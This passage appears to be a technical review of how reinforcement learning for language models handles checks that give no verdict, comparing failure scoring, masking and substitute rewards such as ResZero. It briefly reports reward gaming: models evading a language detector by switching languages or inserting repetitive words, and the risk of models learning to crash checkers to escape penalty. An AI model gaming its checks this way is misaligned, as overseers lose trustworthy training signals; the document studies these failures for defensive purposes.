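The closest natural case of counting an inconclusive check as a pass comes from training against a language-model judge that answers only yes or no. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten such runs on mathematics problems collapsed. They also report that 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty, so the judge had nothing in them to refute.

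Rewarding outputs that the checker merely failed to refute does not always cause problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with training on stricter ones. This evidence is more direct, because a test suite that misses a bug has not established whether the program is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to write incorrect programs that pass the tests.

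### Right answers scored as failures

Counting inconclusive checks as failures creates the opposite error, which the model can often avoid by changing how it writes. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rejecting a common formula marker barely reduced accuracy because the models soon stopped using it. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. In a milder case cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model learned to put its answers in the "boxed" format that the matcher Math-Verify searches for. That change is harmless, but an English speaker who gets an answer in Chinese may not be able to use it, even though measured accuracy is unaffected.

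If no rewording helps, learning stops. Egashira and colleagues argue that a checker that rejects everything in one subject leaves training there on a plateau. Gupta and Joshi list this among the known training outcomes, but Egashira and colleagues only argued for it and did not run the experiment. The argument applies directly to inconclusive checks, because a group of outputs that all score zero gives no update, whatever caused the zeros. *VerifierBench* describes a checker written by GPT-5.6 Sol that could cause this. It expected structured data, but the correct cases contained a plain user ID, so it failed all nine before examining the result of the task. iCoder-27B's test program that exited without a verdict would have had the same effect.

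In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a widely used answer matcher rejects right answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in the Big-Math collection four times. The matcher rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format, and two language models both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or reference, formatting and notation.

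In most of these cases, the matcher probably could not establish that two expressions were equal, so they are close to inconclusive checks even though the matcher recorded them as rejections. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of right answers that the matcher rejected, so it cannot be used as ρ⁻ in the formula for J.

Software can record a rejected answer separately from a check that failed to run. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) did this in an audit of mathematics checkers and found that some with similar overall error rates fail for different reasons, one because it rejects valid answers and another because it fails to run.

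The lost signal matters most early in training. In one run by Xu and colleagues, the matcher found no right answer for 50% of prompts, whereas the language model used for labeling found none for 35%. So 15% of prompts had at least one right answer but produced no update. Rechecking rejected answers with a small second model raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%.

A check that times out is inconclusive. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) allows 30 seconds per check with the program verifier Dafny and 90 seconds with Nagini, and reports a timeout to the model as a failure to verify. Lowering the limits did not shorten training steps, because the checks ran while the model was generating other outputs. In such a system, a tight limit adds false negatives without saving time. On one MBPP problem in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, correct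 but slow programs passed the original tests but ran out of resources on the stricter suite's large inputs. Scoring these programs as failures is right if speed is part of the task, but otherwise produces false negatives.

*Rate or Fate?* also scored cut-off responses as 0, and suggests this may have lowered J further in runs where accuracy was already falling and responses may have been getting longer.

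A developer who can no longer tell which zeros in the log were missing verdicts can still correct for them on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the usual advantage with a weight of ρ⁻ for a pass and −(1 − ρ⁻) for a fail, where ρ⁻ is the probability that the checker rejects a right output. The weights average to zero for right outputs, so training stops penalizing them on average but still penalizes wrong ones. The derivation assumes that errors do not depend on what the output contains. The method also helped when rejections did depend on format, raising a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in results cited by Gupta and Joshi.

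### Selection for checkability

In the Skywork run, the model could raise its reward by being right more often or by finishing more often. More generally, when inconclusive checks count as failures, a model earns more reward by giving answers the checker can confirm. This is why the plain method beat the elaborate one in the first table.

The same pressure acts between problems. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, done outside reinforcement learning, a language-model verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. J would then be at most 0.51 on the hardest problems, so the signal would be weakest where the model has the most to learn. Acceptance rates also vary by subject, with rule-based matchers accepting 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.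 A model trained on both would get much less credit for its correct answers in science.

Developers often leave problems with hard-to-check answers out of the training set, as Xu and colleagues note. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers and another on 5,000 problems that had produced false negatives. On their benchmark of hard-to-check answers, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second scored 58.6%. A third copy, trained on the false-negative problems with a separate small model correcting the rewards, scored 68.7%. All three scored between 72% and 74% on MATH, where most answers are easy to check.

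This supports the idea that selecting for checkability narrows what a model learns, but the result has other possible explanations. The two training sets came from different collections, and half of the benchmark's 250 questions came from the same collection as the harder set. The experiment also varied the choice of problems, so it is only indirect evidence of what scoring each inconclusive check as zero would do.

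### The neutral label in PRM800K

PRM800K, an early dataset of about 800,000 labels, included a third label so that its creators could postpone this choice. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people at OpenAI's data contractors labelled each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The paper describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguity, but the labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct and reasonable without progress towards the solution, so the label did not mean that the labeller could not decide. When labellers could not complete the task for a step, the researchers discarded that label.

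Lightman and colleagues trained a model to predict the three labels and used it to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. They combined the step scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

| How neutral steps counted | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| As positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| As negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral steps as positive or negative changed the result by at most four problems out of 500, and the better choice depended on how the researchers combined the scores. They called the differences minor and counted neutral steps as positive from then on.

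That result is weak evidence about training, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores and so could not learn to write more neutral steps. The first phase of data collection hints at what might happen if it could. When no positive step was available, solutions continued from a neutral one, and they often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very slow progress.

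Researchers have since replaced much of the human labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that judge a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. These methods give every step a success rate, so the neutral category disappears. *LeanPRM* itself uses the proof assistant Lean to label steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops the learned judge and checks each step against rules derived from declared data types.

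Others later trained models against step-level judges, which makes the treatment of unclear steps more important. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit flaws in such judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from that paper in which a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a step judge's score was used as its reward.

### When failure is a reasonable default

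Counting inconclusive checks as failures takes one line of code and never rewards a model for avoiding a verdict. Its errors are false negatives, which are usually less harmful than false positives because a model can learn to avoid them rather than seek them out. The rule suits cases where wrong outputs cause most of the missing verdicts, as with programs that loop forever or false statements that have no proof. It also works well enough when crashes are rare and random. If 2% of checks crash, J is still 0.98, so a more complicated rule could add little.

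Scoring inconclusive outputs 0 does more harm when the checker leaves a larger share of right outputs undecided. If that share is 2% in one subject and 50% in another, training gets about half as much signal per right answer in the second, and it also pushes the model towards whatever the checker can confirm there. An overall inconclusive rate would hide this difference, but a developer can log these outputs separately and compare the rate across subjects and levels of difficulty. Rechecking a sample would then show roughly how many of them were right.

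Some training goes further and scores an unresolved check below a wrong verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains the checker itself, a judge of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and gives it the lowest reward when it uses up its budget without a verdict. This rule discourages endless investigation, but it also rewards a wrong guess more than admitting that the evidence is insufficient. If developers then use such a judge to score another model, some of its guesses will enter that model's training as ordinary passes and fails.

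## Excluding outputs that the checking system failed to judge

When a test server crashes, a score of 0 penalizes the model for an equipment fault. Some developers of coding agents therefore exclude such outputs from training. They need to limit this to faults the model did not cause, because otherwise training rewards the model for preventing the checker from reaching a verdict when its output would probably fail. The main difficulty is deciding which faults the model caused.

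### The iCoder-27B pipeline

For iCoder-27B, the model for hardware designs and GPU code, people wrote the ground rules, which require separate records for "pass", "fail" and "unjudged". An AI agent, Codex running GPT-5.6-Sol, then decided which failures belonged in the unjudged class and when their number should stop a run. The agent had no permission to weaken the test for correctness. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

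1. Classify the failure, using the closed list of system faults. Besides the crashes and service failures already mentioned, the paper names simulation timeouts as events that can prevent a verdict.
2. Retry the check a limited number of times.
3. If there is still no verdict, record a reward of −1.
4. Mask outputs marked −1, in both the group's statistics and the loss.
5. Halt training if the share of unjudged outputs becomes too high.

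The −1 is a label, not a penalty. All real rewards in this system lie between 0 and 1, so the trainer can recognize −1 as a missing verdict. A 0 would not work as a label because a failed hardware design also gets 0. Let *m* be 1 for an output with a real reward and 0 for one with the label, and let *N* be the number of judged outputs in the group. The trainer then computes

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i r_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i m_i(r_i-\mu)^2,\qquad A_i=m_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

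where ε is a tiny constant.

The label for an unjudged output can harm training if any part of the trainer treats it as a score. GPU programs in this system earn 1 if they are correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference, 0.5 if they are only correct, 0.2 if they compile but give wrong results, and 0.05 if they do not compile. A group might contain one program of each kind and a fifth that the checker could not judge.

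| Program | Advantage with masking | Advantage if −1 counts as a score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | +1.34 | +1.15 |
| Correct | +0.15 | +0.47 |
| Compiles, wrong results | −0.57 | +0.07 |
| Does not compile | −0.92 | −0.14 |
| Unjudged | 0 | −1.56 |

In the right-hand column, training makes a program with wrong results slightly more likely.

Retrying works for temporary faults. If 5% of checks crash at random, one retry leaves only 0.25% without a verdict. Retrying doesn't fix a fault that recurs every time, such as using the wrong simulator version. Yang and colleagues' hardware benchmarks needed three versions of the simulator Icarus Verilog, which differ in the language features they support. Retries should apply only to checks that return no verdict, because rerunning failed tests until they pass would turn every unreliable test into a source of false positives.

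The halt rule is necessary because masking can hide an outage. If the checker fails on most outputs, the rewards for the rest still look normal. With eight outputs per group and an 80% chance that each goes unjudged, about half of all groups have fewer than two judged outputs and provide no training signal.

Masking also protects only the training update, not the selection of tasks. iCoder chooses training tasks partly by the share of outputs verified as successful. If outputs whose checks crashed still count in the denominator, a broken checker makes an easy task look hard, and iCoder may schedule it at the wrong time.

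### Missing verdicts that counted as passes

Early in the iCoder work, some outputs earned full reward without a verdict. Certain hardware tests report an explicit pass once all their checks succeed, but a test program could exit before that point, and the system treated the absence of a failure message as a success. The final rule gives a reward of 1 only for an explicit pass. An exit without one gets 0, unless its cause is on the list of system faults.

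The system reports system faults over a channel that the model's output cannot reach, and it also isolates the programs it tests. It runs each hardware design in a temporary directory, with limits on time, memory, files and processes. It runs each GPU program in a fresh process and returns the results as a message with fixed fields.

These measures should prevent forged error messages, but real faults are harder to prevent. A program might trigger a bug that crashes the compiler, and it would crash the compiler again on a retry. If the system classed that crash as a system fault, the model could still learn to cause it.

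iCoder-27B's benchmark results don't show how much masking helped, because the final recipe also included new data, a distillation stage and other changes to the rewards. The case for masking there rests on the advantage formula and on faults that the agent found during development.

### What repairing the sandbox achieved

While training an earlier coding agent, KAT-Coder-V2, the KwaiKAT team often saw runs crash or improve slowly. They first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. According to their *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), an audit of a sample of early rollouts then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 more steps.

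The team found two large sources of error. First, container images filled about 95% of the sandbox machines' disks at peak times, and constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes so much that 6% to 7% of rollouts timed out. Removing unneeded images earlier reduced timeouts to below 1%. Second, some environment variables overrode the system's configuration, which made checkers read wrong values and return wrong verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. A fix brought these errors below 1% too. The total rate of faulty sandbox feedback fell from roughly 16% to under 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

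This is evidence for repairing the checker, not for masking. Masking could have removed the timeouts but not the wrong verdicts, because a checker that reads the wrong variable still returns a pass or a fail. The comparison was also uncontrolled. The team was developing a new version of the model at the time, so other changes may have contributed to the drop in collapses.

Developers can catch some of these faults before training starts. The KwaiKAT team accepts a new software environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests load and their results are the same across repeated runs. It does not rely on exit codes, which can look normal even when the intended tests never ran. The AI company Poolside requires that each coding task's tests pass the reference solution and fail an empty one, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). This would catch a test suite that cannot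 start, because the reference solution would not pass, and one that treats missing output as success, because the empty solution would pass.

### When exclusion is unbiased

Even a well-maintained checking system will fail to judge some outputs. Excluding them causes no bias if the judged outputs are in effect a random sample of what the model wrote for the prompt. Six judged programs out of eight then give the same update as an ordinary group of six. The sample is random in this sense only if right and wrong outputs are equally likely to go unjudged and nothing the model can change about an output affects that likelihood.

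The bias from breaking the requirement about correctness has a simple formula. Let *s* be an output's chance of getting a verdict, and let *r* be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all verdicts are accurate, the pass rate among judged outputs, *q*, differs from the true success rate, *a*, by

$$q-a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)}{\mathrm{E}[s]}$$

where E[*s*] is the average chance of a verdict. The covariance is zero if right and wrong outputs are equally likely to get a verdict, and positive if right ones are more likely to.

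Excluding unjudged outputs can cause problems even when the covariance between being judged and being correct is zero. Suppose programs that write large log files crash the test server half the time but are right as often as other programs. The pass rate is then accurate, but training uses only half of the programs with large logs. The model could also learn to write large logs mainly when its answer is weak, which would make the covariance nonzero.

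Both requirements concern outputs for the same prompt, so the comparison within each group can still be fair even if one simulator crashes more often than another. Tasks that use the less reliable simulator contribute fewer outputs to training.

A developer who doesn't know why verdicts are missing can still bound the true success rate. If a share *u* of outputs has no verdict and the pass rate among the rest is *q*, the true success rate lies between (1 − *u*)*q*, if all the unjudged outputs are wrong, and (1 − *u*)*q* + *u*, if all are right. For a pass rate of 60%, this range is 58.8% to 60.8% when 2% of verdicts are missing, but 48% to 68% when 20% are, which is a reason to set the halt threshold low. Rechecking a sample of the unjudged outputs would narrow the range.

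Exclusion can also distort results before any check runs. In the iCoder work, a limit on prompt length removed only a few training examples but more than two thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, a hardware benchmark, so the score covered only tasks with short prompts.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes exclusion depend on correctness. When a coding agent's patch fails its tests, the agent gets a second attempt and sees the failed patch and the test output. When the first attempt succeeds, there is no second attempt, and the trainer leaves the empty slot out of the group instead of scoring it 0. If three of eight first attempts succeed and one of the five retries does, the group has 13 members and a mean reward of 0.31. Counting the three empty slots as zeros would lower the mean to 0.25.

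No output exists in those slots, so there is nothing to score. But the set of outputs being compared now depends on which attempts succeeded, so, as Liufu and colleagues note, their update loses the standard guarantee of being unbiased. The trained agent still solved 41.7% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, compared with 38.9% after ordinary GRPO. This case is only analogous to failed checks, and the agent also trained on extra attempts with feedback, but the result suggests that an update can be useful without being unbiased.

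### Why timeouts are rarely random

Timeouts often break both requirements. Many are caused by slow or looping code, which is more likely to be wrong, and the model controls what code it writes.

Suppose 60 of 100 programs are right, and 5% of the right programs and 40% of the wrong ones time out. The checker then judges 57 right programs and 24 wrong ones, so the pass rate among judged programs is 70%, compared with a true rate of 60%. Masking the timeouts avoids penalizing three right programs, but it also leaves 16 wrong ones unpenalized. Scoring all 19 timeouts as failures gives a pass rate of 57%, which is much closer to the true rate.

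Even a timeout caused by an overloaded machine is not fully random. If heavy load doubles all running times and the limit is 30 seconds, a program that normally takes 10 seconds still finishes, but one that normally takes 20 seconds does not. Whether a program times out therefore depends partly on whether the model chose a slower method.

Retrying a timed-out program on an idle machine can help show whether the program or other jobs on the machine caused the timeout. If the program finishes, it is judged as usual. If it times out again, the program is the more likely cause, and a score of 0 is reasonable. Limiting processor time instead of elapsed time would also reduce the effect of other jobs.

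The iCoder rules reflect this ambiguity. A simulation timeout is one event that can prevent a verdict, but in some tasks that ask the model to complete a hardware module, the output can pass only if the simulation runs without a timeout.

### Runs that reach a limit or never submit

Agents that take many steps can run out of time before they produce an answer to check. Poolside's Laguna models face this problem in coding tasks. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains general agents that work through existing agent software such as Claude Code. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a data-analysis agent that has to link its claims to the calculations behind them. The three systems treat incomplete runs differently.

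| System | Event | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Laguna | Time limit or step limit | Reward of 0 |
| Laguna | Malformed tool call, or exit after too few steps | Reward of −0.1 |
| ClawGym II | Explicit sandbox failure | Exclusion from the group's statistics and the update |
| ClawGym II | Time limit | Forced end of the run |
| ClawGym II | Too many branches in one run | Exclusion |
| VeriGraph | No submitted answer, or no successful tool call | No update from the run |
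| VeriGraph | Unreadable reply from the judge model | Score of 0 for answer quality |

In Laguna's training, an agent that times out gets the same reward as one whose patch fails the tests, and 0.1 more than one that gives up early. That ordering makes sense if the aim is to keep agents working, but a slow container can make a good run score 0.

Runs with equal rewards can get different updates because Laguna's trainer compares each run with the average reward of the other runs, weighted by how many tokens the model wrote in each. Suppose a group has a successful run of 10,000 tokens, a failed run of 10,000, and a run of 40,000 that hit the step limit. The failed run has an advantage of −0.2, while the run that hit the limit has −0.5, because its 40,000 tokens lower the average used for the failed run but are left out of its own. Long runs that hit a limit are therefore discouraged more strongly,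 even though their reward carries no extra penalty.

Song and colleagues exclude runs with explicit faults, such as a web error or a sandbox that fails to start. They describe execution timeouts as also unrelated to the model, but handle them separately by ending the run. In their general set-up, the checker scores the agent's workspace when execution stops, so it could still judge what a timed-out run had completed if it can read the workspace.

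Song and colleagues also discard runs with too many branches, which is riskier. A run splits into branches when, for example, the agent software restarts from a shortened history or asks the model to repeat an invalid response. They say that a run with too many branches has usually fallen into repeated or failed generation, and that discarding it keeps corrupted data out of the update. But the model at least partly causes this failure, and exclusion removes the penalty for it. Training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps, so any resulting incentive was too weak to derail it.

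VeriGraph's rules are nearly the reverse of iCoder's. Yang and colleagues exclude an output when the checker fails but score it when the model fails. Jin and colleagues make no update from runs in which the model never submitted an answer, but they score an output as 0 when the judge model's reply is unreadable.

They say they use masking to stop the model from imitating its own malformed runs early in training. However, a run without an answer will usually score below the group's average, so an ordinary update would make such runs less likely, and masking removes that correction.

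VeriGraph combines masking with a penalty for not submitting an answer. If that penalty stays in the group's statistics, it lowers the mean against which the other runs are compared. Suppose three submitted answers earn 0.6, three earn 0.2, and two runs without an answer get −0.3, the lowest reward that the system allows. The mean of all eight is 0.225, compared with 0.4 for the submitted answers alone. The weaker answers are then only 0.025 below the mean instead of 0.2. The penalty therefore encourages the model to submit an answer but weakens the incentive to submit a good one.

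An ablation by Liufu and colleagues also supports continuing to penalize malformed outputs. They used a variant in which all attempts in a chain shared the final reward, and removed the penalties for invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning. Training success fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps. This was a single run with an unusual reward scheme, and removing a penalty differs from masking, but both weaken the training signal against malformed output.

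### Responses cut off at the token limit

A response that reaches the token limit before stating an answer raises the same problem. DAPO, the 2025 training method that also replaces groups with equal rewards, masks these responses, leaving them out of the loss. In its ablation, adding this masking to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. A later step added a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in VeriGraph.

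In later experiments, masking helped less when longer responses were allowed. *Part I*, a comparison of training tricks, found that masking helped under an 8,000-token limit but did little under a 20,000-token one. In the Skywork experiments, masking brought no gain at 32,000 tokens. But DAPO's set-up, where masking helped, also allowed about 20,000 tokens, so the limit is not the only factor. The model and the task probably matter too, since they determine how many sound answers the limit cuts off.

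A likely explanation is that a short limit cuts off many responses that would have ended correctly, while a long limit mostly cuts off responses that are stuck. Yang and colleagues' data fit the claim about long limits. Across tens of thousands of outputs, the mean reward fell from about 0.27 for the shortest responses to 0.03 for those of middle length and 0.02 near the limit. None of the longest responses earned full reward, and they repeated fragments of reasoning or code. Masking such responses would mostly discard accurate negative feedback.

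Raising the response limit did not produce more useful training signal either. Yang and colleagues instead limited the combined length of the prompt and response, which left room for long hardware specifications and cut off the unproductive end of long responses.

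## Substitute rewards when a proof attempt settles nothing

When JURY-RL finds no proof of the majority answer, none of the eight outputs in the group has a verdict. Masking them all or giving them all the same score would produce no update, so Chen and colleagues compute a substitute reward, ResZero, from how many of the eight outputs gave each answer.

### How JURY-RL scores a group

The system needs no answer key. It handles each problem as follows:

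1. The policy writes eight solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the candidate, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.
3. One model translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, in up to eight versions. A second model picks a version that it judges faithful to the original.
4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof and stops at the first one that Lean accepts.
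5. If there is a proof, every solution that reached the candidate gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
6. If there is no proof, ResZero sets all eight rewards.

A simpler fallback would be to reward answers that match the majority anyway. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority and so correctly earned nothing. This protection weakens as the policy settles on one answer per problem. In another run they describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

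### The ResZero formula

Let *M* be the set of outputs that give the majority answer, *R* the remaining outputs, and α the majority's share of the group. For an output *i* in *R*, let *z* be the share of the other outputs in *R* that give the same answer. ResZero then sets the reward

$$r_i=\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[i\in R]\,(z_i-\bar z)\;-\;c\,\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[i\in M]\;+\;c\,\alpha^2$$

where z̄ is the average of *z* over *R*, and *c* is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.01.

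The first term ranks the minority answers by support, rewarding those above the minority average and penalizing those below it. The second subtracts a small penalty from each majority output's reward. The third adds the same amount to every output's reward so that the rewards sum to zero. GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway, so the third term matters only for training algorithms that use rewards directly.

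Scaling by α had no effect in the reported experiments. The factor is meant to strengthen the correction when the policy is confident about an answer it cannot prove. But α multiplies every term, and the experiments used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which cancels any common factor.

### Two worked groups

Suppose five outputs answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and the prover finds no proof of A. The majority share α is 0.625. Each B agrees with one of the other two minority outputs, so its *z* is 0.5. C agrees with neither, so its *z* is 0, and the average is 0.333. The rewards are:

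- A: −0.00625 + 0.0039 = −0.002
- B: 0.625 × (0.5 − 0.333) + 0.0039 = +0.108
- C: 0.625 × (0 − 0.333) + 0.0039 = −0.204

The table shows the advantages after normalization, for this group and for one with seven votes against one.

| Fallback | A (5 votes) | B (2 votes) | C (1 vote) | Majority of 7 | Lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority reward | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
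| ResZero | −0.03 | +1.20 | −2.26 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Chen and colleagues describe ResZero as a penalty on the unproved majority answer. In the first group, however, the five outputs with that answer have a combined advantage of only −0.13. The update mostly raises the probability of the second most common answer and lowers that of the rarest.

In the group with a lone dissenter, the dissenter has no other minority output to agree with, so the formula would divide by zero. The paper's appendix therefore sets the first term to zero. The dissenter then gets a reward of about +0.008 and each majority output gets −0.001. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. The dissenter's advantage is as large as that of a single proved answer among eight, and it would be the same for any positive *c*.

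The appendix also works through an example with votes of 4, 3 and 1, and the formula reproduces its rewards of −0.025, +0.108 and −0.225. But the example uses a *c* of 0.1, ten times the value used in the experiments, and doesn't normalize the rewards. With normalization, the majority's advantage would be −0.24, compared with −0.02 for a *c* of 0.01.

The same inflation occurs whenever the minority outputs all agree or all differ, because the first term is then zero for every output. If all eight outputs give different answers, the tie-breaking rule picks one as the "majority", and that output gets −2.65 while the other seven get +0.38 each. If all eight agree, every reward is zero and there is no update, so ResZero cannot correct a unanimous mistake.

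This may explain the results of an experiment on the size of *c*. With *c* at zero, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training, but it stayed high with every positive value tried. A *c* of 0.1 slightly lowered accuracy. According to the formula, *c* hardly matters in a group like 5–2–1, but in a group like 7–1, whether there is any update depends on *c*.

ResZero would have a much weaker effect in a trainer that omits the standard deviation. The lone dissenting answer would get an advantage of +0.008, less than a hundredth of the +0.875 that a single proved answer would get.

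### What the ablation found

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, keeping the proof step and changing only the fallback. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks: five in mathematics, two in code, one in instruction following and one in general knowledge. The random fallback rewards a candidate chosen at random.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
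|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Proof, otherwise zero reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise random reward | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise majority reward | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Majority reward without proofs | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

ResZero was the best fallback for all three models and performed nearly as well as training with true labels. But giving zero reward when a proof attempt settled nothing already produced most of the improvement over the untrained model: 83% of it for Qwen3-1.7B, 68% for Llama and 95% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the zero-reward runs, only the groups with a proof produced updates.

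On Qwen2.5-7B, ResZero's average score is 0.67 points higher than zero reward's because of its gain on AMC, a set of competition problems, where it scored 47.3% against 41.1%. The average over the other eight benchmarks was the same. ResZero tied with true labels overall, but true labels gave better results on AIME 2024 (18.3% against 13.8%) and AIME 2025 (11.3% against 7.5%). ResZero made up the difference mainly on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro.

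Two rows of the table should match but don't. If the system rewards the majority whether or not a proof exists, the rule is identical to majority reward without proofs. Yet the scores differ by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Under the published formula, both versions reward an unproved majority equally, so the formula doesn't support Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the lower scores are a sign that this reward speeds up collapse. Either the code differs from the formula, or runs with the same reward can produce very different scores.

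This makes the leads of 0.67 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.22 on Llama too small to rely on without repeated runs. It doesn't mean that every score in the table is uncertain by several points, since collapsing runs probably vary more than stable ones.

### Right answers without a proof

The verifier returns 0 both for a wrong answer and for a correct answer it failed to prove. On the training set, the pipeline had a recall of 88.0%, so it failed to prove about one in eight correct majority answers. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it certified were wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the original problem.

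In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of groups with a correct majority rose from 50.9% to 67.9% over 400 steps. Combining these shares with the pipeline's recall and precision gives an estimate of how the groups divided.

| Majority answer | Start of training | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certified | 44.8% | 59.8% |
| Wrong but certified | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Right but unproved | 6.1% | 8.1% |
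| Wrong and unproved | 40.9% | 21.1% |

The estimate assumes that recall and precision stayed constant. It fits the measured share of certified groups, which rose from 53.0% to 70.7%.

Among the unproved groups, the share with a right majority roughly doubled, from 13% to 28%. The majority that ResZero treats as suspect was therefore right more often as training went on, although ResZero applied to fewer groups. False certificates affected even more groups than missing proofs, and they do more direct harm because every output with the wrong answer gets full reward. At the start, the pipeline certified about 17% of wrong majorities. Its J was therefore about 0.71, lower than the 0.88 estimated earlier on the assumption that wrong answers normally have no proof.

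A failed proof is weakest as evidence against the majority answer when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose 90 of 100 seven-to-one majorities are right. With the same recall and rate of false certificates, the pipeline would fail to prove about 11 right majorities and 8 wrong ones. An unproved majority would still be more likely right than wrong, yet ResZero would give the lone dissenter an advantage of +2.65.

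These mistakes can also repeat because the system stores all verification results to avoid checking the same problem and answer twice. If the prover fails to verify a correct answer once, the stored failure can trigger ResZero each time that answer wins the vote again.

Even so, training worked about as well when many proofs were missing. Chen and colleagues raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90% by increasing the number of proof attempts from one to 16, and final accuracy stayed similar. This is probably because ResZero has little effect on the majority answer in groups like 5–2–1. Chen and colleagues instead credit the verifier's high precision, but precision stayed near 85% in all the runs, so the experiment could not test its importance.

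### Truth or diversity

ResZero can promote a right answer only if the minority contains one. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the share of groups with a wrong majority and a right minority answer was 7.6% at the start, 9.3% at its peak and 5.4% at step 400. Between 78% and 85% of groups with a wrong majority contained no right answer. So when ResZero promotes a runner-up, it usually replaces one wrong answer with another. By step 400, about 8.1% of groups had a right but unproved majority, compared with the 5.4% that had a wrong majority and a right minority answer.

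Sending more answers to the prover did not help either. Training runs that checked the top one, two or three answers all reached about 72% on a validation set of 5,000 MATH problems.

The evidence for preserved diversity is stronger. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right, so it favors models that try different approaches. The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks, with *k* between 4 and 16.

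| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.59 | 46.26 | 56.77 |
| Proof, otherwise zero reward | 47.97 | 44.31 | 61.39 |
| Proof, otherwise random reward | 50.25 | 45.58 | 57.42 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 59.41 | 48.48 | 64.04 |
| True labels | 55.36 | 45.46 | 62.48 |

ResZero's lead over zero reward is larger here than in the first table, reaching 11.4 points on the smallest model. ResZero also beats true labels on all three models. A better signal about truth could hardly explain that result, because true labels already give the right answer to every problem.

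But variation alone is not enough. Random reward gave a higher pass@k than zero reward on the two smaller models, but a lower average score in the first table on all three. ResZero adds variation with less disruption because it often leaves the majority alone and favours minority answers that more than one output reached.

The most plausible explanation is that the model learns which answers are right from proofs, while ResZero mainly keeps it from settling on one answer too early. ResZero could also lead the model to correct answers indirectly, because a promoted runner-up may become the majority the next time the problem appears and then get its own proof attempt. But training went through the problems only six times, so this had few chances to happen on any one problem. Replacing ResZero with a plain bonus for diverse answers would test the first explanation directly, but none of the four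 fallbacks was such a bonus.

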